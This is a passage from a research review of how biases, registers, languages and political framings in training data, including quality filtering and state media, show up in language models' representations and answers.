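| 20 | 31.0% | 96.1% | 78.9% |

Selection bias here is how much more often the model chooses an occupation with one gender of pronoun than with the other, averaged over occupations. Replacing ten attention heads, 1 percent of the total, removed about a fifth of this bias and improved accuracy. This is decent evidence that a few heads contribute to the bias. But most of the bias remained, replacing twenty heads worked less well than replacing five, and the experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen heads.

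*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows that this missing comparison could matter a lot for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Alam audited DiffHeads, a published method that prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. DiffHeads scores every attention head separately on the unfair and the fair answers, then switches off the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones.

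Alam first found that the heads' scores seemed to track the length of the answers. In Qwen, a map of heads based on length had a correlation of −0.95 with the map based on fairness, and further correlational checks were consistent with this. In an experiment, Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1 percent of the variation in the scores. Across all answers, the wording of the prompt explained 64 percent of the variation. Alam also could not tell whether the heads responded to unfairness or simply to words like "men", because in 59 of 60 brief answers the fairness label coincided with whether the answer named one of the groups.

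Switching off the ten selected heads didn't make either model fairer. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76 percent to 78 percent with one version of the selection and to 87 percent with another. In Llama, it rose from 71 to 80 percent with one version and fell to 58 percent with the other, but Alam excluded the lower result because nearly a third of the answers were impossible to classify as fair or unfair. Damage that leaves a model unable to complete a stereotype can lower its share of unfair answers without making it fairer.

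In one control, switching off random sets of ten heads from the same layers gave between 64 and 100 percent unfair answers in Qwen, so a single random set is a poor baseline. In a second control, switching off the heads that scored highly only on fair answers changed 21 answers from fair to unfair across the two models and none from unfair to fair. The test could therefore detect an effect of attention, but the effect was on whether the models declined to answer. Alam used 60 questions to select heads, while the original method used 2,516, so the failure may partly reflect the smaller sample.

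*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to detect stereotypes from a model's internal states, with an accuracy of about 73 percent for GPT-2 Small and 80 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. Switching off around a fifth of the units, a whole head at a time, made the stereotypes undetectable. But when the researchers switched off the neurons that contributed most to detection, the models' measured bias fell only slightly, so a component can contain information about a stereotype and still have little influence on the answer.

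*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found the same gap with features, which are directions in a model's vectors that respond to particular concepts. Removing features linked to stereotypes sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. For disability, removing one set of features from a Llama model increased bias by 0.28 on average, while removing a set from a Gemma model decreased it by 0.09. These features come from vectors that combine the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks. None of the experiments described here switches off both attention heads and whole feed-forward layers on the same test, so they leave open how much of a bias passes through each.

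### Mirrors, amplifiers and the wrong yardstick

In the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, which presents no new data, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) claim much more broadly that language models amplify human bias. They write that studies typically find effects exaggerated relative to both the training data and the people who produced it. The evidence is much better for exaggeration relative to the people than relative to the data.

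Of the five works they cite for this point, one is about image generators, and most of the others compare models with people. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), for example, measured how much more emotional models portray women as being than men. When prompted in Korean, Claude showed a gap of 2.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 among people in South Korea and 0.98 among people in the United States. Claude greatly exaggerated a human difference, but this comparison doesn't show what the training text contained.

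Text can be more stereotyped than the beliefs of the people who write it. Suppose 70 percent of the sentences about nurses in a corpus use "she", people asked to guess a nurse's gender say "woman" 60 percent of the time, and a model writes "she" 70 percent of the time. The model is more biased than the people asked and exactly as biased as its corpus. Decoding could raise the model's figure further without changing the weights.

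Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the research they describe came from outsiders without access to the training data. So for most of the models involved, nobody has compared the model's bias with the bias in its data, as the first claim requires. They make a better case that some biases have no obvious source in the data, such as a preference for text written by language models, or preferences between invented groups that a model develops while making a series of choices. But these would be additional biases, which a model can acquire without exaggerating anything in its corpus.

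They conclude that cleaner data would help but probably wouldn't be enough. The scoring study partly supports this, since its models widened a gap already in the human scores. But the most effective remedy in that study was also a change to the data, and editing pronouns reduced bias in OLMo 2. Among other measures, Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to disclose their data sources and give researchers versions of each model from successive stages of training. If researchers had the training text itself, they could compare a large language model's bias with the bias in its data, as Wang and colleagues did for science answers.

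## How over-represented registers, domains and languages show in the model

Researchers can compare a model with its training data more easily for registers, domains and languages than for social biases, because some developers publish their corpora and software can label each page. A skewed corpus could affect a model's representations (the vectors inside it), its abilities (what it gets right on tests) or its output (what it writes), but a skew in one need not appear in the others. For example, a model trained mostly on English can still answer a French question in fluent French.

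### Training on one register at a time

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each of the nine main registers in the English part of HPLT 2.0, an open collection of web text in which a classifier had labelled each document's register. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The scores are average accuracies on nine multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would get about 31 percent.

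| Register | Typical texts | Tokens available (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | wikis, information sites | 695 | 43.7% |
| Narrative | news, blogs | 545 | 44.1% |
| Informational persuasion | advertisements | 421 | 39.3% |
| Opinion | reviews, sermons | 416 | 44.7% |
| Interactive discussion | forums | 314 | 43.1% |
| Machine translation | automatically translated pages | 306 | 37.4% |
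| How-to instructions | recipes, guides | 100 | 44.7% |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches | 32 | 42.2% |
| Lyrical | songs, poems | 20 | 35.8% |

Informational description has 22 times as many tokens as speech and 35 times as many as lyrics. Speech makes up about 1 percent of the total, although most people talk far more than they write. The counts are approximate, partly because a document can have several labels or none.

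Myntti and colleagues also trained models on narrower groups of text. Training on news, which is part of the narrative register, gave a score of only 41.8 percent, despite the 404 billion tokens available. Descriptions of things and people gave 45.2 percent, and documents that mix instructions with information gave 46.5 percent. Only this last group beat a random sample of the whole collection, which gave 45.7 percent.

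Combining registers worked better still. The researchers started with equal parts of the mixed documents, instructions and descriptions, then added one register at a time while keeping the shares equal:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Mixed documents, instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| The same plus opinion | 47.5% |
| The same plus opinion and narrative | 47.2% |
| The same plus opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
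| The same plus opinion, narrative, discussion and speech | 46.5% |

The best mixture also beat FineWeb, a widely used filtered web corpus, which scored 46.6 percent. Each addition reduces the share of everything else, so the drop after adding forum discussions doesn't prove that forum text is harmful. The researchers trained only one model per dataset, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance, though the gap of nearly three points between news and opinion is less likely to be.

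These results concern abilities, and they depend heavily on the tests. The instructions model was among the best on PIQA, which covers how to do things with physical objects, and among the worst on MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. The opinion model did well on questions about common sense and social situations. The news model did better on MMLU than its average score would suggest, perhaps because MMLU includes politics and business. None of the nine tests requires writing a poem, so the lyrics model's low score is weak evidence of whether lyrics are useful training text. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tests puts some registers at a disadvantage.

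In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of text and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. For MMLU, the predicted mixture included 17 percent academic writing and 5 percent tutorials. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, it included 2 percent academic writing and 20 percent tutorials. A developer who judges training text by MMLU will therefore end up with a different corpus from one who uses HellaSwag.

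The register experiment shows how useful 100 billion tokens of each kind of text are, but not what happens when a register is twice as common in an otherwise normal corpus. It also doesn't show whether a model trained on news writes in a news style, because all the tests are multiple-choice.

### How a quality filter selects registers

Most developers use a quality filter to remove some crawled web pages before training, which also changes the mix of registers. They choose examples of good text and of ordinary web text, train a small classifier to tell the two apart, and keep the pages it scores above a threshold.

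What a quality filter counts as good text depends on the examples used to train it. According to *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), the filter for the DCLM corpus was trained to separate ordinary web pages from two sources treated as good text: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written conversations, and ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit. A page can therefore score well because it sounds like a helpful explanation, whether or not it is accurate. The filter for FineWeb-Edu uses a small model that predicts the rating Llama 3 would give a page for how educational it is.

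The effect on the corpus is simple to calculate. If register $r$ has a share $p_r$ of the original text and the filter keeps a fraction $k_r$ of it, its new share is

$$p_r'=\frac{p_r\,k_r}{\sum_s p_s\,k_s}$$

The sum in the denominator is the fraction of all text that the filter keeps. A register's share of the text grows if the filter keeps a larger fraction of that register than of the text as a whole.

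Wettig and colleagues measured this on 200 billion tokens of web text, from which they kept the 30 billion that each filter scored highest. They sorted pages by topic and by format, a category close to register:

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
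| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

By the formula, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 63 percent of the knowledge articles, 2 percent of the user reviews and 15 percent of the text overall. A model that reproduced this filtered corpus exactly would look strongly biased towards encyclopedic prose if we compared it with the web. Whether a model amplifies a register therefore depends on which version of the corpus we compare it with.

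Stricter thresholds tend to increase the skew. Suppose the scores of encyclopedic pages and forum pages each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and encyclopedic pages score 1 point higher on average. A threshold at the forum average keeps 84 percent of the encyclopedic pages and 50 percent of the forum pages, a ratio of 1.7. A threshold 2 points higher keeps 16 percent and 2.3 percent, a ratio of 7. Some developers raise the threshold as training goes on. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the top 50 percent of text by educational score in one late phase and the top 35 percent in the next.

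Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They copied the share of each topic and format combination in the filtered data, but picked the pages within each combination at random. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised average test accuracy from 51.6 to 54.2 percent. Copying its mix raised accuracy to 53.8 percent, which is 84 percent of the gain. For the DCLM filter, the mix accounted for only 35 percent of the gain, so most of that filter's benefit came from choosing better pages within each combination.

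Training on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter helped the model answer more exam questions correctly but made it worse at predicting ordinary web writing. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 12.1 to 14.7 on unfiltered web text. That is like going from guessing among 12 equally likely tokens to guessing among nearly 15.

A filter can also respond to style alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia. For about 7 percent of them, the FineWeb-Edu filter changed its decision from exclude to include. Even the particular sample of good examples matters. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), changing the filter's random seed affected the final models' test results more than changing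 the language model's training seed.

Developers can limit these side effects by setting the mix of categories first and then filtering within each category, so that forum posts are compared only with other forum posts. When Wettig and colleagues did this with the FineWeb-Edu filter, using a mix chosen to suit MMLU and HellaSwag, average accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.2 percent. A looser threshold might also help. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filters are useful mainly for removing bad text, and that small collections of excellent text lack the variety needed for pretraining.

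### Whose writing the filters drop

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined whose pages are lost to filtering, using 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The study ran ten filters on another page from each site. One reproduced GPT-3's filter, which favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Removing the tenth of all pages that scored lowest on this filter would remove 33 percent of those by home inspectors, and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would keep 38 percent of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality classifiers and language models tested.

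Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even when both wrote on the same topic. The researchers had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford editors. Scores were also unrelated to the wealth of a website's country. Region did affect the results of the tools that check whether a page is in English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some pages included Chinese passages or names that the software didn't recognise as English.

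Lists of banned words can cause a similar problem. The developers of C4 removed every page containing a word from such a list, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that pages mentioning identities such as "lesbian" and "gay" were among the most likely to be removed.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open corpora for African American Language (also called African American English). A classifier identified it in 0.18 percent of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.03 percent in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu. Of 16 filters compared on RedPajama-v2, 13 were more likely to remove these documents than documents in mainstream white American English.

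The classifier makes these figures hard to interpret. Native speakers checked a sample of C4 texts and found features of the dialect in only 45 percent of those the classifier rated at 50 to 60 percent probability. They found them in 23 percent of texts rated at 90 percent or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison of filters used documents rated at 80 percent or more, so some of the filters may have been removing junk.

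Still, Deas and colleagues found that C4's banned-word list reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature they measured in the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Most filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than song lyrics or tweets in the same dialect. But the web contains few such transcripts, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

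These three studies of whose writing gets filtered out examined text, not trained models. They show whose writing is scarce in a corpus. Models trained on that corpus are likely to be weaker in those varieties, but the studies didn't measure this. Some of the writers would rather keep their work out of training data, so the scarcity isn't always a loss to them.

### Dataset traces in a model's output

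The mix of training text shows in what base models write. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, first trained a 160-million-parameter classifier to identify which web corpus a passage came from. It was right 75 percent of the time on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which are all made from the same web crawls with similar filters, compared with 33 percent for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right about 87 percent of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63 percent.

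Much of the difference between corpora is in their layout. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the source corpus fell from 87 to 72 percent. A simpler classifier that counted words but ignored their order still got 63 percent, so vocabulary differs as well. DCLM is especially easy to recognise because the software that extracted its text often put blank lines between sentences.

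They then tested the output of three base models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 passages from each model, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2 percent of these passages to the right corpus, compared with 89.8 percent for original text. Because the classifier wasn't trained on any model output, it couldn't have relied on habits of the models that were unrelated to their training data.

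This shows that a corpus leaves recognisable traces in a model's output, but it doesn't rule out amplification. If a model exaggerated the typical features of its corpus, its passages would be at least as easy to classify. The better test is whether a model trained on several sources reproduces their proportions. Mansour and Heckel used two 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on known mixtures of four and seven sources, including books, computer code and Wikipedia. They generated 2,048 passages from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. For most sources, the share of passages was close to the source's share of the training text.

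The main exception was that the classifier confused C4 with general Common Crawl text, because C4 comes from Common Crawl. If 70 percent of a model's output resembles Common Crawl and the classifier mislabels a tenth of that as C4, the estimate will include 7 percent C4 even if the model's training data contained none. This happened, to some extent, with the four-source model, which was trained on Common Crawl but not C4. The method is also less reliable when two corpora contain the same sources in different proportions.

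At this coarse level, the output comes closer to reproducing the training mixture than to exaggerating it. But the experiment used single-token prompts, which give almost no information about what kind of text should follow. A longer prompt would usually determine the register. For example, a model given half a recipe will normally continue with instructions, however rare recipes are in its corpus. Assistant models also need a different test, because post-training shapes their style and they tend to respond to a single token by offering help.

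### English as an internal pivot

English dominates many corpora more than any register does. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), 89 percent of Llama 2's training data was English. Several researchers have concluded that models trained mostly on English use it internally as a pivot, a language through which they process all the others. In some other languages, state media supply a good part of the available text.

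The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vectors in an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When a model translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, for example, an earlier layer might give a high probability to "flower". *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examines sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the lens showed something close to English before the target language appeared. Steering the models by adding vectors to their internal states also worked better with vectors computed from English than with vectors computed from the language of the text.

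The steering result is stronger evidence than the lens alone because steering changes what the model does. But it doesn't settle whether the model has a pivot. A model trained mainly on English may represent concepts more cleanly in English text, which would make English steering vectors more accurate even without a pivot.

When a model uses a pivot language, the choice seems to follow the training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites work finding that models trained largely on Japanese, including an adapted version of Llama 2, default to Japanese instead of English. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also concludes from several earlier studies that the pivot follows the training data. This counts against the idea that English is inherently better suited to being a pivot.

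Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether the result depends on the method. They compared the logit lens with two alternatives, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One, the tuned lens, first learns to convert each layer's vectors into the form that the last layer uses. The other works without using words: it learns where each language's vectors usually lie in a layer, then calculates which language a new vector most resembles.

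An invented example with one number per vector shows how these methods can disagree. Suppose that vectors for English text centre on 0 and those for Turkish text on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A vector at 3 is much closer to the Turkish centre, and if both languages are equally common, the location method gives Turkish a probability of

$$\frac{e^{-(3-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3-4)^2/2}+e^{-(3-0)^2/2}}=0.98$$

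Now let the output vector be 1 for "flower" and 0.7 for the Turkish word "çiçek". The scores are then 3 and 2.1, and the softmax gives "flower" a probability of 71 percent. The model's internal vector looks Turkish by its location, even though the word it would most likely produce is English. English words might have this advantage because they get far more training than their translations.

The methods disagreed in this way on the real models. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens gave English a much larger share than the location method did, especially in Llama 3.1. Like the location method, the tuned lens favoured the language of the question, but it is trained to predict the last layer, so it may hide a real English stage. The location method is also biased, because it is trained on vectors labelled by the language of the input.

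The amount of English also varied between models. Bayazit and colleagues gave three models translation tasks that involved no English and tracked the probability of the English word across layers. This probability was often high in Llama 2, lower in Aya-23 and lowest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. When the location method found a language other than the prompt's in Apertus, that language was almost never English. Turning a base model into an assistant made little difference.

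The location method and the decoding method usually picked different languages even after longer training, in saved versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo 2, which is trained mostly on English, decoding gave a confident answer in a language other than the text's more often as training continued. If most of those answers were English, as the researchers suggest, the bias toward English in decoding grew during training.

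Multilingual models may represent a concept in a form that several languages share, and that form may lie closest to English words when most of the training text is English. The simple claim that these models think in English therefore goes beyond the evidence. Bayazit and colleagues cite experiments by Dumas and colleagues that partly separated a concept from the language of the output by changing a model's internal states. Findings on other models are also compatible with both descriptions. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues for the view that English is the default internal representation, while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites research that found language-neutral concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

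Nearly all of this evidence concerns representations. A model can pass through an English-like state and still write correct Turkish, so the output alone may not reveal a pivot. Pivoting may also weaken a model's abilities, since *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports that going through English lowers the quality of translation from French to Chinese. Bayazit and colleagues leave open whether the disagreement between their methods predicts such failures. Researchers could test this by training models that differ only in their share of English, then comparing their internal vectors and their mistakes in other languages.

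## How political and other framings in the data reach the model's answers

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) quotes two English-language reports about the same event. Russian state media wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian state media wrote that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". The two reports differ mainly in their framing. A model trained on far more reports with one framing may lean toward that framing in its answers.

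It is harder to tell whether the model's answers are more slanted than its corpus. Researchers can count "he" and "she" in both the corpus and the output, but they usually measure framings on one scale in the text and on another in the answers. They can therefore show that the two slants are correlated, but not which is larger.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the fullest attempt to follow a political framing from training text to answers. Its six studies focus mainly on "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

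Study 1 looked for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web crawls. Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity between their sets of five-word sequences was at least 0.2. For example, two documents with 100 distinct sequences each would match if they shared 20. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

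There are about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. Only 12 percent of the matches to state text came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

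Study 2 tested whether commercial models were trained on such text, since their developers don't publish their training data. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words and compared the continuation with the original. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the material, but it doesn't show how much of it was in their training data, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often.

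### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

In Study 3, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining versions of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was scripted news, the second was other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length, and the third was a sample of CulturaX without state-coordinated text. They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English examples, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining.

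After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and general Chinese text an even smaller one. The two kinds of news covered similar topics, so the difference in their effects is evidence that the scripted wording or framing matters, beyond the language and subject. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

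The 80 percent figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Suppose the favourability of each model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and training raises the average by $\delta$. The new model then wins a comparison with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A win rate of 80 percent corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. If the original answers ranged from hostile to friendly, that would be a large change. If they were all nearly alike, it could be a slight change of tone.

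The study also didn't rate the training articles on the same scale, so it can't show whether the model's answers are more slanted than the articles. They may have had little room to be, since articles that follow a government script are presumably almost all favourable to the government. The answer about autocracy reads like a reproduction of the scripts.

The experiment's conditions also made it unusually easy for the framing to influence the model. Scripted news made up all of the added text, compared with 1.64 percent of Chinese documents in CulturaX, and it was added at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence than it does earlier. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they stress that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

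### One question in two languages

If commercial models have absorbed state-coordinated media, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Study 4 tested this by asking the same questions in both languages. English is the natural comparison because it dominates the training corpora and models may use it as an internal pivot. The researchers translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

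With a language model as the judge, the figures were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. So the larger model in each family had the wider gap. Study 5 found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

In study 6, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their official language's speakers. They asked four commercial models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to its government than the English one. In the countries with the freest media, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so.

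The studies support different kinds of conclusion:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | State-coordinated text is present in an open corpus |
| 2 | Nothing | Commercial models have probably trained on such text |
| 3 | Training text | Scripted news causes more favourable answers in small open models |
| 4 and 5 | Language of the question | Language changes the answers; the link to state media is an inference |
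| 6 | Language of the question | The effect of language is correlated with press freedom |

Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even without state involvement, which could also explain the results of studies 4 and 5. Developers may also do more post-training in English, which could make English answers more critical or more guarded. A general tendency to be positive in Chinese is a less plausible explanation, because Chinese prompts did not consistently produce more favourable answers about the United States or Britain. They did produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in several models.

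Study 6 makes simple national pride a weaker explanation, since pride should also appear in countries with a free press. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect. But Studies 4 to 6 don't measure the slant of the text in each language, so they can't show whether the models exaggerate that slant.

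### State media in 136 countries

Li and colleagues measured how much of the training text in each language comes directly from state media. They matched web addresses against a list of state and public outlets, using FineWeb for English and its companion FineWeb-2 for other languages. The result is a collection of 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. It includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as outlets under state control. The last column multiplies the first two:

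| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from state-controlled outlets | State-controlled share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media make up only 1.0 percent of pages in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese, because both languages have so much other text. Waight and colleagues found a higher Chinese figure, 1.64 percent in CulturaX, but they also counted copies on other sites, while Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Only 12 percent of the CulturaX matches came from known government or news sites, which is about 0.2 percent of the corpus. The agreement with Li and colleagues' figure is partly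 luck, since the corpora and the lists of outlets differ, but it suggests that counting by website can miss most of the state text in a corpus.

In English, the share of state media pages that come from state-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all pages, so state-controlled pages only rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and under those labels the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, is state-controlled. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.

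State media can also influence answers without any training. Many AI systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Adding Wikipedia articles to the prompt made the English answers agree with Wikipedia more often in seven of eight settings. Adding state media made them agree with Wikipedia less often in eight of sixteen settings and more often in two. The answers differed most between languages when each question came with English-language articles from the state media of the country where the question's language is spoken. When a chatbot searches the web, a slanted answer may therefore come from the retrieved pages rather than the weights.

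### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested newer commercial models: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models rated their agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times in each of 112 languages. Each pair contains a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian framing. For example, one pair attributes the 2022 invasion either to Russia's concerns about its security or to its ambition to dominate Ukraine.

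The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. If a model scores the first group at 20 and the second at 70, the balance is −50. The balance was negative, and so leaned towards Ukraine, in every language:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
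| Sango | −27.3 |

Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared it with three outside measures. Countries whose languages produced relatively pro-Russian answers had more favourable public opinion of Russia ($r$ = 0.57 across 35 countries). They also supported Ukraine less in United Nations votes ($r$ = 0.38 across 183 countries) and gave it less aid relative to the size of their economies ($r$ = −0.71 across 41 donors). Many countries share a language, which could inflate these correlations, but they became slightly stronger when countries with the same languages were counted only once.

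Some of the differences could come from how well the models handle each language. Suppose a model would have a balance of −70 in a language it handles well. If it misinterprets a third of the statements in another language and scores both sides of those equally, its balance there would be about −47, which looks more pro-Russian only because of the errors. This may help explain the result for Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic with little text on the web. It is a poor explanation for the Russian and Mandarin results, since both languages have plenty of text online.

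These results are not evidence that the models exaggerate the framing in Russian state media. In Li and colleagues' English data, articles from Russian state-controlled outlets outnumber those from Ukrainian ones by about 50 to 1, yet the models lean towards Ukraine in English and even in Russian. Other text or post-training must outweigh the influence of those articles. Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may explain the differences between languages, but does not trace them to training text. Ordinary writing by people with different opinions could produce the same differences.

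### Left and right in six training sets

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined domestic politics in both the data and the models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They took large samples from six English training sets and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (which includes documents with no political content), with one of the models breaking ties.

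| Training set | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | last stage of OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

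The post-training data contains less political text, but what it contains is more lopsided.

The ratios depend on how accurately the classifier labels documents. On a test set of news articles, it correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. If it misses left-leaning documents at the same rate in the training sets, the true ratios are higher than those in the table.

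Neutral documents are so numerous that mislabelling a small share of them could push the ratios either way. The classifier assigned a side to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since it labelled only 6 percent of Dolma 3 as political. But if it wrongly labelled just 1 percent of the roughly 445,000 neutral documents in that sample as left-leaning, the true ratio would be 1.34 instead of 1.77. If it labelled that 1 percent as right-leaning instead, the true ratio would be 3.13. The published margin of error, from 1.73 to 1.82, covers only sampling error.

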